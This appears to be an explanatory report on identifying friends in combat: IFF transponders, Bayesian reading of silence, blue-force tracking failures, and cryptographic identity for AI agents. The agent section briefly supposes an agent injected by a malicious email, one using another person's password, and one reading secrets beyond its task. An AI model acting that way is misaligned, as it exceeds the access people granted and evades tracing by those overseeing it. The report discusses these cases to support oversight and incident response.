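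About a week before the shootdown, another command officer had faced a similar choice when F-15 pilots prepared to attack an Iraqi aircraft. He had determined that it was outside the no-fly zone, and he too suspected a trap, so he told them to stop. They ignored several calls, but turned round when he ordered them back to their patrol point or to base. That evening some of the pilots asked him whether he was a "combat player". His superiors backed him and told the F-15 detachment that the command officer's decisions were final.

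## How does identification friend or foe work, and what does each design give up?

IFF failed in several of these shootdowns, but even working equipment can only confirm friends. A craft that gives a reply an enemy cannot fake is friendly, but one that gives no reply may be an enemy or a friend with a broken set. Over several decades, engineers have made the reply much harder to fake, but they have not found a way to identify an enemy from the lack of a reply.

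### The exchange

In an IFF system, interrogators send challenges and transponders answer them. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, describes the American Mark XII system in *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (1993). The exchange has four steps.

1. A radar detects an object. The interrogator's antenna points the same way as the radar's and sends a challenge in that direction, as a short series of radio pulses.
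2. A transponder on the craft receives the pulses. In an encrypted mode, it checks that the challenge is genuine and ignores it if not.
3. The transponder sends a coded reply in all directions, on a second frequency.
4. The interrogator checks the reply and matches it to the radar contact by direction. The operator's screen then shows the contact as friendly.

Direction matters because a reply to a challenge sent everywhere would show only that at least one friend was somewhere in the area. No antenna is perfectly directional, so part of the challenge leaks sideways and can trigger a reply from a friend the radar is not pointing at. Some interrogators therefore send a second signal in every direction except the intended one, and a transponder stays silent if it receives that signal more strongly than the challenge.

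Interrogators cost more than transponders, and in 1993 many fighters had no interrogator. Their pilots could prove they were friendly when challenged but could not challenge other aircraft.

### From fixed codes to Mode 5

Early systems were easy for an enemy to copy. In 1939 the US Navy mounted metal rods on a pole above a destroyer and turned them with a motor, which made the ship's radar echo rise and fall in a regular rhythm.

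The later Mark X sent each challenge as a pair of pulses. The gap between them, 3, 5 or 8 microseconds, determined which of three types of reply, called modes, the transponder sent. At first a reply could show only that an aircraft was friendly. An improved version had 12 positions in the reply, each with or without a pulse, which gave 2¹² = 4,096 possible codes and let an operator tell one aircraft from another. Civil air traffic control adopted the same formats. None of these signals was encrypted, so an enemy who listened could send the challenge to find friendly aircraft or the reply to pass for one.

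Mode 4, the encrypted mode of Mark XII, came out of a programme that began in 1954. Its challenge consists of four timing pulses and up to 32 encrypted ones, and a transponder replies only if the challenge is valid under its own key. The reply is three pulses, sent after one of 16 possible delays. If the correct delay changes unpredictably with each challenge, an enemy who guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of being right once and a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right four times in a row.

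Encryption stops an enemy from composing a valid challenge but not from recording one and replaying it. The recording works until the key changes, and friendly aircraft that receive it will give away their positions. Changing the key was slow because crews read the values from printed keys and set them in the transponder mechanically. Even without a recording, an enemy could try scores of guessed challenges per second.

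A system can prevent replay by making codes expire before anyone can reuse them. The US Navy flight-tested such a system in the late 1960s. The designers of Mark XV, the planned successor to Mark XII, intended to change codes about every second. Each set would have generated the same sequence from a shared starting key, so thousands of aircraft, ships and ground units would have needed closely synchronised clocks. The Pentagon cancelled Mark XV in December 1990 because of its rising cost and complexity. It had forecast a need for at least 17,000 sets, but could not have afforded to equip every craft.

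Resistance to jamming had added more to that price than cryptography. OTA therefore pointed to the cheaper option of fitting new cryptographic computers to the existing sets and accepting that an enemy could still jam those sets.

Mode 5, which is replacing Mode 4, uses a new signal format and modern encryption for both challenge and reply, according to *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF* from the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E. It also randomly varies the delay before each reply so that replies from two aircraft flying close together do not interfere with each other. Its cryptographic units keep track of the time of day, according to the manufacturer's data sheet, General Dynamics Mission Systems' *Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Crypto for Mark XIIA (Mode 5)*. A shared clock lets a transponder reject a challenge that was valid earlier.

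Short-lived codes alone do not stop an enemy aircraft from immediately relaying a challenge to a friendly aircraft elsewhere and sending back the genuine reply. The detour takes time, so the reply would seem to come from farther away than the radar contact, and an interrogator could detect the relay by comparing the two distances. Mark XV's designers also planned to make each reply only as strong as the distance required, which would have made it harder to pick up and pass on.

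### What a reply gives away

A transponder that answers a radio challenge also reveals its location. In the best-documented case, the Americans exploited this weakness in the enemy's IFF during the Vietnam War.

American fighters there carried missiles that could hit aircraft farther away than their crews could see, but the crews could not tell whose aircraft they were shooting at. Air Force and Navy crews soon went back to identifying targets by sight, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *AFHF Member Authors*. This protected their colleagues but made the fighters easier to shoot down, because they had to come close enough to see their targets. GAO's *Critical Considerations in Developing Improved Capability To Identify Aircraft* describes the same drawback for the United States and some NATO forces.

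Early in 1972 the Air Force moved ten F-4 fighters with secret equipment called Combat Tree to Udorn in Thailand. North Vietnam's MiG-21s carried transponders so that ground controllers could follow them, and Combat Tree let the F-4s pick up the replies. Charles DeBellevue, who operated it from the back seat, calls the method eavesdropping in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bob Lodge and the Making of Air Force Vietnam Aces*. He also writes of interrogating a MiG, so the crews apparently did not have to wait for a North Vietnamese radar to trigger a reply.

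On 28 August 1972 DeBellevue detected a MiG-21 in this way at about 70 miles, and he and his pilot, Steve Ritchie, shot it down. In a fight that May, the F-4's ordinary radar had picked up MiG-21s approaching head-on at about 17 miles, so the transponder made the aircraft detectable at roughly four times the distance.

Combat Tree gave American crews positive evidence that an aircraft was hostile, which their own IFF could not. A MiG that answered a North Vietnamese challenge identified itself as North Vietnamese. The crews still had to avoid hitting their own side. Two groups of F-4s were converging on the same MiG that day, and DeBellevue and Ritchie approached from below partly to keep their radar from locking on to another F-4.

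Hankins (2019) recounts in *Making a MiG-Killer* that North Vietnamese pilots switched off their transponders to escape Teaball, an American system that combined radar with intercepted signals. But this cut them off from the ground controllers who had been their main advantage. If they also kept radio silence, they risked being hit by their own side's missiles.

American pilots made the same choice. Several told OTA that they had turned off their Mark XII sets on entering enemy airspace in Vietnam, and others had done so more recently around the Mediterranean. They feared that the transponder would reveal them when it answered a challenge, even a friendly one. Turning it off made them safer from the enemy, but any friendly crew that challenged them would see an unknown aircraft.

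Mode 5 offers a way round this problem. Just before firing, a crew can send a special challenge called a lethal interrogation, which a friendly transponder answers even when set to standby. According to the US Navy, as reported by FlightGlobal, this lets friendly craft avoid transmitting the rest of the time. In return, the pilot gives up some control, because the transponder may reveal the aircraft when the pilot wants to stay silent. An enemy who obtained the keys could use the same challenge to find aircraft whose pilots were trying to hide.

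### Keys, captured sets and faults

An encrypted system works only for units that have the current key. In *Avoiding Fratricide*, another chapter of its 1993 report, OTA notes that some front-line forces in Europe, including army air-defence units, found handling keys so burdensome that it held back their training. The keys were classified only as "confidential", and OTA suspected that the users' attitude was part of the problem. Even so, a security procedure that discourages soldiers from practising with IFF makes mistakes more likely.

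Modern equipment needs less frequent key deliveries. The General Dynamics unit, for example, can store up to three months of keys. But anyone who captures a unit may then have three months of future keys, which is why the unit stores them encrypted.

If an enemy obtains a key, every reply made with it is doubtful until all friendly forces have a new one. A captured transponder that still holds valid keys could answer as a friend. OTA discusses the risk of keys falling into enemy hands but cites no case in which an enemy used a captured set to pass as friendly. Once the keys change, the captured set no longer gives valid answers, but its new owner can load other keys and use it for their own forces. OTA therefore considered sharing equipment with temporary allies a harder problem than sharing keys, which the United States could change after the alliance ended.

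Captured or purchased equipment can also help an enemy send challenges. A magazine article on the digital newsstand Magzter attributes Combat Tree to a covert acquisition, presumably of the type of IFF equipment the MiGs carried.

Faults are better documented than captures. At a large test off the US East Coast in June 2013, the Navy could not at first use the Mode 5 interrogator of Aegis, the combat system on its cruisers and destroyers, because the published start-up instructions were wrong. DOT&E also found that Aegis and Patriot, which are among the systems most likely to fire at an aircraft their crews cannot see, needed to get better at using the lethal interrogation. Some command systems could not pass on information from Mode 5 replies because the services had not all adopted the same version of the message format. A friendly aircraft could therefore answer correctly and a missile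 crew elsewhere might still not know.

The *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Combat Identification* (1996) supported deferring major improvements to Mark XII and stressed making sure that existing sets worked and that operators knew how to use them. This was sensible advice, but the services evidently did not follow it well enough, since Mode 4 still performed poorly in Iraq in 2003.

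A friend without a transponder cannot answer a challenge. GAO's *Combat Identification Systems* (1995) criticised the US Army and Navy for developing separate systems that could cost more than $4 billion and identify only friends with compatible equipment. Partial coverage is a particular problem for a challenge-and-reply system because a crew that gets no answer does not know whether the other craft has a transponder.

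### What silence is worth

A valid reply is evidence that a contact is a friend, but a contact that does not reply can only be classed as unknown. The Defense Science Board described such a contact as "not a friend, but not necessarily a hostile".

As with the Patriot batteries in 2003, the chance that a silent contact is hostile depends on how many friends are about and how often they fail to answer. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 friendly craft for each enemy, that 1% of friends fail to answer a challenge and that 99% of enemies fail to answer. On average, 10 friends and 0.99 enemies are silent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a silent contact is hostile is:

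0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 10) = 0.09, or about 9%

A crew that fired at every silent contact would therefore hit about ten friends for each enemy, even though 99% of friends answer correctly. The next table varies the number of friends per enemy and the share of friends that fail to answer, while keeping the share of enemies that fail to answer at 99%.

| Friends per enemy | 0.1% of friends silent | 1% of friends silent | 10% of friends silent |
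|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 100 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |

The chance that a silent contact is hostile depends almost entirely on the number of silent friends per enemy, which is the ratio of friends to enemies multiplied by the friends' failure rate. When that number is 10, the chance is about 9%, whether there are 1,000 friends per enemy with a 1% failure rate or 100 with a 10% failure rate. If every enemy stayed silent instead of 99% of them, the chance in the first example would rise only from 9.0% to 9.1%. Engineers can therefore make silence a better sign of an enemy mainly by making friendly sets more reliable.

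Challenging the same contact again helps only if the cause of the first failure was temporary. If friends fail independently each time, perhaps because signals overlap, only one friend in 10,000 fails to answer two challenges in a row, and a contact that is silent twice has a 91% probability of being hostile. A transponder without power fails every time, so if all failures are of this type, the probability stays at 9%. If half the failures are temporary and half are permanent, the probability rises only to about 16%. These figures assume that enemies who could not answer the first challenge cannot answer the second.

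Evidence of a different type can do more. AWACS can sometimes follow an aircraft from the moment it leaves an enemy airfield, and some radars can identify the type of jet engine from the echo of its spinning blades. In OTA's example, an IFF check and a separate recognition system each mistake 10% of friends for enemies, but only 1% of friends fail both if the errors are independent. OTA warns that the errors may not be independent. For instance, battle damage can disable an aircraft's transponder and also change its radar echo.

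Someone still has to decide how to treat contacts that remain unknown. In the example with a 9% probability, if the crew cannot wait or look more closely, firing makes sense only if letting an enemy through would do about ten times as much harm as hitting a friend. This helps explain why armed forces use different rules in different places. According to OTA, the US Navy requires an aircraft approaching a carrier in wartime to prove it is friendly, because a single attacker could disable a ship with thousands of people aboard. Fighter pilots defending a wide area with several layers of defences behind them assume an unknown aircraft may be friendly until they have evidence that it is hostile.

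Both rules can lead to deaths. The British Tornado's crew died under a rule that allowed a missile battery to fire without proof of hostility. After the 1991 Gulf War, some people alleged that overly strict identification requirements had let an Iraqi fighter escape and later shoot down an American jet. The Pentagon disputed this at the time and thought a ground-launched missile had probably hit the jet. Even if the Pentagon was right, a rule against firing at uncertain targets will sometimes spare an enemy.

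The Defense Science Board illustrated the choice with a graph of losses. Friendly-fire deaths are lowest if nobody shoots, but the enemy then kills more people. If crews shoot at everything, they kill many of their own. Total losses are lowest somewhere in between, and better identification reduces them further because commanders can let crews fire more freely. The graph is a sketch rather than a fit to combat data, so commanders cannot use it to find the point where losses are lowest.

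### Four questions for any identity scheme

IFF designers have had to answer four questions that also arise for computer programs, including AI agents.

- **Who may ask?** If anyone can ask, strangers can check an identity but can also track whoever holds it. This worried the US armed forces when civil aviation introduced Mode S, which gives every aircraft a permanent number. An opponent could collect the numbers over years and learn, for example, how often particular aircraft went for maintenance. One proposal was to give the services a block of numbers to shuffle among their aircraft, so that others could recognise a military aircraft but not which one. If only the operator can ask, this problem disappears, but so does the benefit to outsiders. Such a scheme would have given Hugging Face no way to check the agents it found in July 2026.

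- **Who must answer?** A designer has to decide whether friends may refuse, as pilots did when they switched off their transponders, and what to do about friends who have no equipment. Compulsory answers make silence more informative, but they also let a challenger expose a friend who has good reason to hide.

- **What does silence mean?** Whoever sets this rule needs an estimate of how many friends will fail to answer, including those with faulty sets or outdated keys. The rule may also differ from place to place, as it does between a carrier and a wide area. A company might treat a process without a valid identity more severely near its password store than on a test machine.

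- **What happens when a key is lost?** Until the key is replaced, an enemy who has it can answer as well as a friend. Replacing it quickly shuts the enemy out, but friends who have not yet received the new key also fall silent. In the example with 1,000 friends per enemy, suppose the change raises the share of silent friends from 1% to 5%. The probability that a silent contact is hostile then drops from 9% to 2%, so crews should be slower than usual to treat silence as a threat until the change is complete.

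## Why did friendly-force tracking fail to prevent attacks on friends?

In 2003 few ground troops had anything like IFF. Blue-force tracking was meant to show commanders where their own troops were before anyone took aim. The US Army rushed a satellite version into service for the invasion of Iraq that March. Within about a week of the invasion's start, American A-10 attack jets had fired on US Marines at Nasiriyah and on a British column near Basra.

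### From a position report to a shared map

*A Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005), which the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation produced with the British Ministry of Defence, describes how the friendly-force tracking system worked.

1. A GPS receiver in a vehicle calculates the vehicle's position.
2. A terminal sends the position to a satellite.
3. A central hub combines it with the positions of all the other equipped vehicles.
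4. The satellite sends the combined picture back to every terminal, which shows each vehicle as an icon on a digital map.

Each terminal reported its position every five minutes, or when its vehicle had moved 800 metres. Headquarters also received these positions and added them to a wider picture of the war.

A tracker reports its position without being challenged, so a friendly unit can appear on the map even if nobody suspects it is there. But a gunner facing an unknown vehicle cannot use the system to challenge it. Plavcan, an official in the tracking programme, told the military communications association AFCEA that the system was not a true identification friend or foe (IFF) technology because its data did not arrive in real time. The map also showed very little about the enemy. An empty spot could hold Iraqi tanks, civilians or friends without a tracker.

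### What the troops had in Iraq

The invasion force used about 900 satellite trackers. The US 3rd Infantry Division had around 150, enough for every combat company. The British had 47 for 34,000 troops, or one for every 723. Two of the three British brigades had no trackers below the level of a battalion or similar unit.

One icon on the map stood for many vehicles, and it could be in the wrong place even when the tracker worked perfectly. Some British units put the tracker in the commander's vehicle. When the commander drove to a higher headquarters for a briefing, the icon moved too, and the map showed the whole unit at the commander's location.

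The positions could also be old. According to StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2017), data often took up to five minutes to arrive. A vehicle moving at 30 km/h covers 2.5 km in that time and may drive another 800 metres before its next report, so its icon could be 3.3 km behind it. The later version of the system was ten times faster.

Different forces also used different systems. The 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit received a single tracker, had problems with both it and the Marines' own equipment, and stopped using them. British and Marine commanders had agreed to use trackers to coordinate a handover of positions, but they went back to sending liaison officers once the Americans came under fire. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better “Blue Force” Tracking* describes how the Pentagon was still trying to reduce the number of separate systems in 2004. *Army fields next-generation blue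 force tracking system* (Schwerin, 2011) reports that the Army had equipped five brigades with a version that worked with the Marines' systems.

Some of these problems came from haste. Contractors fitted some British trackers just five days before the troops crossed into Iraq, and some operators had only an hour or two of training. In some vehicles, the commander could not see the screen while looking out of the hatch.

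### Two A-10 attacks in March 2003

On 23 March, Marines were fighting for two bridges at Nasiriyah. Charlie Company had taken the northern one and, under heavy fire, asked for air support. According to the Southeast Missourian's *Communication breakdown blamed for friendly fire incident*, a Marine air controller south-east of the bridge cleared two A-10s to attack vehicles north of it without realising they belonged to Charlie Company. The jets attacked several times before anyone told them to stop.

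The Los Angeles Times' *Report Details ‘Friendly Fire’ Casualties in Deadly Battle* recounts that units around the city had lost radio contact and commanders no longer knew where all their troops were. Neither newspaper mentions a tracker, so tracking was probably absent or nobody consulted it. The trackers communicated by satellite and did not depend on the battalion's radios, so an icon north of the bridge might have warned the controller if one of the company's vehicles had carried a tracker and the controller had been able to see a screen.

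Five days later, two A-10s attacked British armoured vehicles near Basra and killed Lance Corporal Matty Hull. Their air controller had told the pilots that the area was "clear of friendlies". BBC News reports that the controller meant an area north of a canal, where Iraqi forces had been seen, but the jets were south of it, over a small Household Cavalry force. The British vehicles carried orange panels to mark them as friendly, but the pilots mistook the panels for rocket launchers.

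The division's Household Cavalry squadron had one tracker. Even if it was with the column and working, the pilots almost certainly could not see its icon, because they relied on the radio for the positions of friendly troops. A screen in front of the controller might not have helped either, because the controller would have looked north of the canal, found no friendly troops there and given the same answer. To catch the mistake, the pilots and the controller would have had to compare the coordinates each was talking about.

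Official inquiries disagreed about the blame. The American inquiry exonerated the pilots, while a British board concluded that they should have sought clearance from ground controllers before firing (Asharq Al-Awsat). In 2007 a British coroner ruled the attack unlawful (JURIST, *UK coroner rules US 2003 Iraq ‘friendly fire’ attack that killed soldier*, 2007). The coroner said the pilots should have flown lower to identify the convoy and had not been acting in self-defence (Los Angeles Times, *Soldier’s death under U.S. fire called criminal*). The British criticism of the pilots is persuasive because the panels gave them reason to recheck the location.

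### The changed battery

On 5 December 2001, an American air controller in Afghanistan was directing a B-52 bomber against a Taliban outpost north of Kandahar. According to StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2002), the controller had used a handheld GPS receiver to calculate the target's coordinates for Navy jets, then recalculated them in the Air Force's format. The battery was low, so the controller changed it, and the receiver restarted showing its own position. The controller passed those coordinates to the bomber.

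The 2,000-pound bomb landed about 100 metres from the troops. It killed three Americans and injured 19, Rhem (2001) reported the same day in *Third U.S. Service Member Succumbs to 'Friendly Fire' Wounds*. Five Afghan fighters also died, according to the *Defense Department Report, December 5*. The bomb hit a command post where Hamid Karzai, soon to be Afghanistan's interim leader, was present. That detail and the explanation about the battery come from a press report quoted in *friendly fire deaths traced to dead battery* (2002), not from a published inquiry.

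Blue-force tracking played no part in the strike. The receiver correctly showed the controller's own position, but the controller mistook those coordinates, which looked like any others, for the target's. The Pentagon responded with more training. That would help, but a simple automatic check would probably have been more reliable. A device that compared the target coordinates with the controller's own position before the bomber received them would have found that they matched.

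### The ridge in Afghanistan

In the best-documented of the four cases, an American B-1B bomber killed five US soldiers and one Afghan soldier on 9 June 2014. U.S. Central Command's *Investigation Report of the Fixed Wing Close Air Support Airstrike* (2014) reconstructs the strike almost minute by minute.

The soldiers were waiting in a valley for helicopters when they came under fire. Several climbed a nearby ridge for a better position and began shooting. The bomber's crew saw the muzzle flashes and reported them to the air controller, who was more than a kilometre away and took the flashes for enemy fire. Somebody on the ground had heard by radio that part of the team was moving uphill, but the people planning the strike did not share that information effectively.

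The controller had a second way to recognise friends. The soldiers carried infrared strobes, and the controller twice asked the bomber's crew whether they could see any. They said they could not. But the bomber's camera, the Sniper pod, detected only wavelengths of 3.3 to 5.0 microns, and the strobes shone at 0.81 to 0.91. The pilots' night-vision goggles could pick up strobes at up to 7,000 metres, but the aircraft was circling more than 8,000 metres away. The crew could not have seen the strobes with either device, so their answer was no evidence of whether the people on the ridge were friends or enemies.

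Neither the crew nor the controller knew that the pod could not detect infrared strobes. Three minutes after the bombs fell, the controller asked whether it could, and the crew said yes.

The friendly position in the strike request was also wrong. The controller said the nearest friendly troops were 300 metres west of the target. The team's last reported position was about 140 metres south-east of the target, and it was still on the pod's screen. The crew sketched the target and the friendly positions on a card instead of entering them into their digital map. Six minutes after the request, they asked the controller to confirm the 300 metres. The controller did, and nobody pointed out the mismatch.

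The bombs fell about 20 minutes after the request because the crew needed four passes to release them. During that time, the aircraft had the correct position of the soldiers who had stayed in the valley, though not of those on the ridge. That position would still have shown that the target was dangerously close to friendly troops, but no one consulted it. Some of the other tracking data was out of date, and some was wrong.

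An automatic tracker could have corrected the position if the soldiers on the ridge had carried one. They had moved only about 150 metres, too little to trigger an immediate report from the 2003 system. But that system also reported every five minutes, so it would have shown their new position several times before the bombs fell. Coverage is the harder problem, because in 2003 even the well-equipped American division tracked companies rather than groups of five or six soldiers.

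*B-1 Bomber Crews Defend Sniper Pod After Friendly Fire Incident* (2018) covers a later dispute over whether the pod was really to blame. The pod could not detect strobes, which was dangerous mainly because everyone assumed it could. If they had known about this limit, the controller would have needed other evidence before calling the people on the ridge enemies.

### Six ways for tracking to fail

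The cases and the troops' experience in Iraq show six separate weaknesses, and fixing one often does not help with the others.

| Failure | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Partial coverage | 47 trackers for 34,000 British troops | A tracker for every group that might be fired on separately |
| Stale positions | Data up to five minutes late in 2003 | Showing the age of each position |
| Incompatible systems | Army and Marine equipment in Iraq | A common format, tested before the operation |
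| Data that never reaches the person deciding | The A-10 pilots near Basra | A screen in the cockpit, or a controller who checks the same coordinates |
| A wrong entry that looks right | The controller's own position in 2001, "300 metres west" in 2014 | Comparing the target with every known friendly position |
| Treating an empty map as proof that no friends are there | The missing strobes in 2014 | Knowing how many friends would fail to appear |

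The last failure depends on the first. Suppose an unknown vehicle is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, and the map shows nothing at its position. If one friendly vehicle in ten has a tracker, the chance that the unknown vehicle is friendly falls only from 50% to 47%. If nine in ten have one, it falls to 9%, and if 99 in 100 do, to 1%.

Better coverage can therefore put the remaining untracked friends in greater danger. If only one friendly vehicle in ten carried a tracker, a sensible crew would ignore an empty map and look for other evidence. If nine in ten carried one, the crew might well fire, and about one target in eleven would be a friend. A nearly complete list of a company's AI agents could mislead responders in the same way.

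### Did tracking help?

Commanders who had enough trackers valued them highly. The 3rd Infantry Division reported that the system worked "phenomenally well". Some of its units operated up to 200 km ahead of their headquarters, beyond ordinary radio range, and used the trackers to send and receive orders. At a bridge over the Euphrates, one brigade expected another to arrive four hours behind it. The tracker map showed that parts of the second brigade were up to eighteen hours behind, so the first brigade took up a defensive position and waited.

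Researchers for the Office of Force Transformation asked soldiers how much of the improvement from all their new equipment was due to the trackers. Eight Americans gave an average of 58%, and 21 British soldiers gave an average of 12%. The samples are small, and the Americans also had more training and a greater need for long-range communication. Still, the gap is about what one would expect if a tracking system becomes useful only once most neighbouring units use it.

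None of this shows that tracking reduced fratricide. The researchers left fratricide out of their study because public data were unreliable, other data were secret and some investigations were still under way. They also had no British brigade without trackers for comparison, so they used earlier exercises. The Army cancelled a formal test planned for 2003 because the test unit went to war, according to *Force XXI Battle Command, Brigade and Below/Blue Force Tracker (FBCB2/BFT) Block I*. Based on other tests and experience from the wars, the Pentagon's test office judged the system effective.

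Plavcan said that, on the information gathered so far, no unit with the technology had been involved in a friendly-fire incident. The attack on the Household Cavalry seems to contradict this, unless Plavcan was counting only the vehicles that carried trackers. Even a perfect record would be weak evidence that trackers prevented such incidents. StrategyPage's *Intelligence* (2009) counts 26 friendly-fire cases in Iraq in 2003, without giving a source. If trackers made no difference and equipped units made up a twentieth of the troops at risk, there would be a 26% chance that none of those cases involved them, or 6% if they made up a tenth.

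It is also hard to measure the trackers' effect by comparing wars. StrategyPage lists 34 friendly-fire cases and 47 deaths among American and British forces in the 1991 Gulf War, against 26 cases and 26 deaths in 2003. But the ground fighting in 1991 lasted only five days, and the 2003 invasion differed in length, tactics and opponents as well as in its use of trackers.

The number of friendly-fire deaths is also uncertain. Eighteen Marines died at Nasiriyah. Investigators attributed eight of the deaths to enemy fire and could not determine the cause of the other ten, according to the U.S. Air Force's *friendly fire investigation findings released*. The true figure for 2003 could be as low as 16 if the total of 26 includes those ten, or as high as 36 if it does not. Inquiries can also take years to become public. In December 2003, Britain finished investigating an attack on a Royal Marine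 landing craft, but it published the report 26 months later, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*.

The attacks that tracking prevents are even harder to count, because when a commander sees a friendly icon and tells a crew to hold fire, there are no casualties and usually no inquiry. To learn how many there are, armies would need to record these near misses as carefully as they record deaths.

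## What can a cryptographic agent identity prove?

A valid cryptographic identity proves that whoever sent a message could use a particular secret key. If the key belongs to one run of one agent and nobody else has obtained it, a responder can learn within seconds which run is reading the company's passwords. The responder still has to find out whether anyone intended the run to do that. If the agent found somebody else's password and used that instead of its own key, its identity won't help the responder trace what it did.

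### Keys and signatures

The method relies on two linked numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. A program uses the private key to calculate a signature for a message, and anyone with the public key can check the result:

signature = Sign(private key, message)

Verify(public key, message, signature) = valid or invalid

As long as the algorithm is sound, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key, and changing one character of the message makes the signature invalid. Unlike a password, the private key doesn't have to be sent to the website that checks the signature, so the website stores nothing that a thief could use to sign.

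By itself, a signature identifies a key, not an agent. Someone has to link the two, usually by issuing a certificate, which states that a public key belongs to a given name until a set time. The issuer signs the certificate with its own private key, so anyone who steals that key can create as many identities as they like.

### One agent, step by step

Suppose the developer who went home at six had asked an agent to list every password on the server that was more than a year old. The agent has to look in the company's password store, then ask an outside cloud provider which of the keys are still in use. Three existing standards can together give it an identity for this job:

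- SPIFFE gives names and keys to workloads, which are running pieces of software. SPIRE is a program that puts SPIFFE into practice.
- OAuth lets software use an account within limits, without the account's password.
- HTTP Message Signatures is a method for signing web requests.

Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* recommends much the same chain inside a company, from checking the workload to exchanging tokens. The example chain has six steps.

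1. An administrator registers the agent beforehand, noting for instance which program file it uses, which account it runs under and which servers it may run on.
2. When the agent starts, it asks SPIRE for an identity. It needs no password, because SPIRE asks the operating system which process sent the request and compares the answer with the administrator's entry.
3. If the details match, SPIRE issues a certificate with a public key and a name, such as spiffe://company.example/inventory/run-4821. By default the certificate expires after an hour, and SPIRE replaces it for as long as the process runs.
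4. The agent sends two tokens to the company's authorisation server, one standing for the developer and one proving its own identity. Following the OAuth token exchange standard, RFC 8693, the server returns a new token that names both.
5. The password store checks the new token's signature, expiry time and permissions, then answers the agent.
6. The agent signs its request to the cloud provider using HTTP Message Signatures, RFC 9421. The provider downloads the matching public key from the company's website and checks the signature.

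SPIRE checks the program, not the instructions that the program receives. An agent that has just read a malicious email still runs from the same program file under the same account, so SPIRE will keep renewing its certificate.

The name in the example identifies a single run only because the company registers each run separately. If it registered just the inventory program, every run would have the same name, and the responder could not tell tonight's run from yesterday's.

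The token in step 4 is the delegation record. It is usually a JSON Web Token, a compact set of claims that an issuer can sign, encrypt or both (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2026, *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices*). RFC 8693 allows both impersonation and delegation. In impersonation, the token names only the developer, so the agent's actions look like the developer's own. In delegation, the token also names the agent as the current actor. If that agent delegates part of the job to another, the next token can list both, with the newest actor outermost. A service must base its decision only on the developer and the newest actor. The earlier actors are included for information only, but a responder needs them to trace the chain.

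### What the responder would read in the log

The password store and the cloud provider would record different fields.

| Log | Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password store | Time and action | 02:40:07, read "billing-db" | What happened |
| Password store | Subject (sub) | The developer | The person the agent acts for |
| Password store | Actor (act) | inventory/run-4821 | The agent and the run |
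| Password store | Audience (aud) | Password store | The service that may accept the token |
| Password store | Scope | secrets:read | What the issuer allowed |
| Password store | Expiry (exp) | 02:45:00 | When the token stops working |
| Cloud provider | Signature-Agent | agents.company.example | The web address that publishes the key |
| Cloud provider | Key ID (keyid) | A fingerprint of the public key | Which key signed the request |
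| Cloud provider | Created, expires | 02:41:10, 02:42:10 | When the signature is valid |
| Cloud provider | Covered components | Domain, method, path | Which parts of the request the signature protects |

In the original example, the log showed only the developer's account. Now the responder can look up run 4821, read its task and stop that run without locking the developer out.

The scope field can permit more than the developer intended. Here the developer wanted only the names and ages of the passwords, but the store has no permission for names alone, so "secrets:read" also lets the agent read the passwords themselves. The log shows nothing wrong when it does, and only the text of the task shows that the agent went too far. The subject field shows only that the authorisation server accepted a login as the developer's. A thief with the developer's password could have logged in and started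 the agent.

The cloud provider sees neither the run nor the developer. According to *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a valid signature shows only that the holder of a key published at that web address signed the protected parts of the request. It does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. The paper is a draft from Web Bot Auth, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet.

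A responder should also check which parts of the request the signature protects. At minimum, the draft requires it to cover the website's domain and the address of the key, but not the method (the action requested) or the path (the page). Anyone who has seen such a signature can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires, and the recommended limit is 24 hours. A provider's log could therefore show a valid signature on an order to delete a key when the agent had only asked whether the key was in use. Signing the method and path as well prevents most of this. Protecting the request's content requires another field, which is optional in the draft.

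A careless check could even lead a victim to blame the wrong company. If a website looks up a key without checking which address published it, an attacker can sign a request with a key from their own address and name another company's. The site would accept the signature and attribute the request to that company, which could not discover the mistake because the site never contacts its address. The draft therefore requires websites to look up the address and the key together.

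Giving the provider more information would mean less privacy for the developer. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) gives the example of someone whose agent books a flight to a job interview that they want to keep secret from their current employer. If every website could link that agent's requests to each other and to a person, the sites could together work out the plan. The Web Bot Auth draft recommends keys that represent a company or a role, never an individual. This is a reasonable compromise for incident response because the company can record which key belongs to which run in its own log.

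### Where the standards stand

The general standards are finished. The IETF published token exchange in 2020 and HTTP Message Signatures in 2024, and companies already use SPIFFE and OAuth for ordinary software. The parts specific to agents are still being developed. Meunier (2025) announced the first Web Bot Auth drafts in May 2025, and the working group's September 2026 version is still a draft.

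At the IETF's 127th meeting, in San Francisco, two working groups discussed whether the name of an OAuth client refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. Flanagan reports that earlier work had not always distinguished the two. The difference matters in an incident because a company that can name only the software may have to stop every copy to be sure of stopping the right one.

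NIST is preparing practical guidance. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing standards apply to agents. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The demonstration was still being planned in November, and the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, invites further comments. NIST announced in September that it had finished its guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse (NIST, 2026). *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October.

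The project covers agents inside a company. Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. Starting with internal agents is sensible, because a company can require them to carry identities. But the first guide will not help an organisation in Hugging Face's position, facing a stranger's agents.

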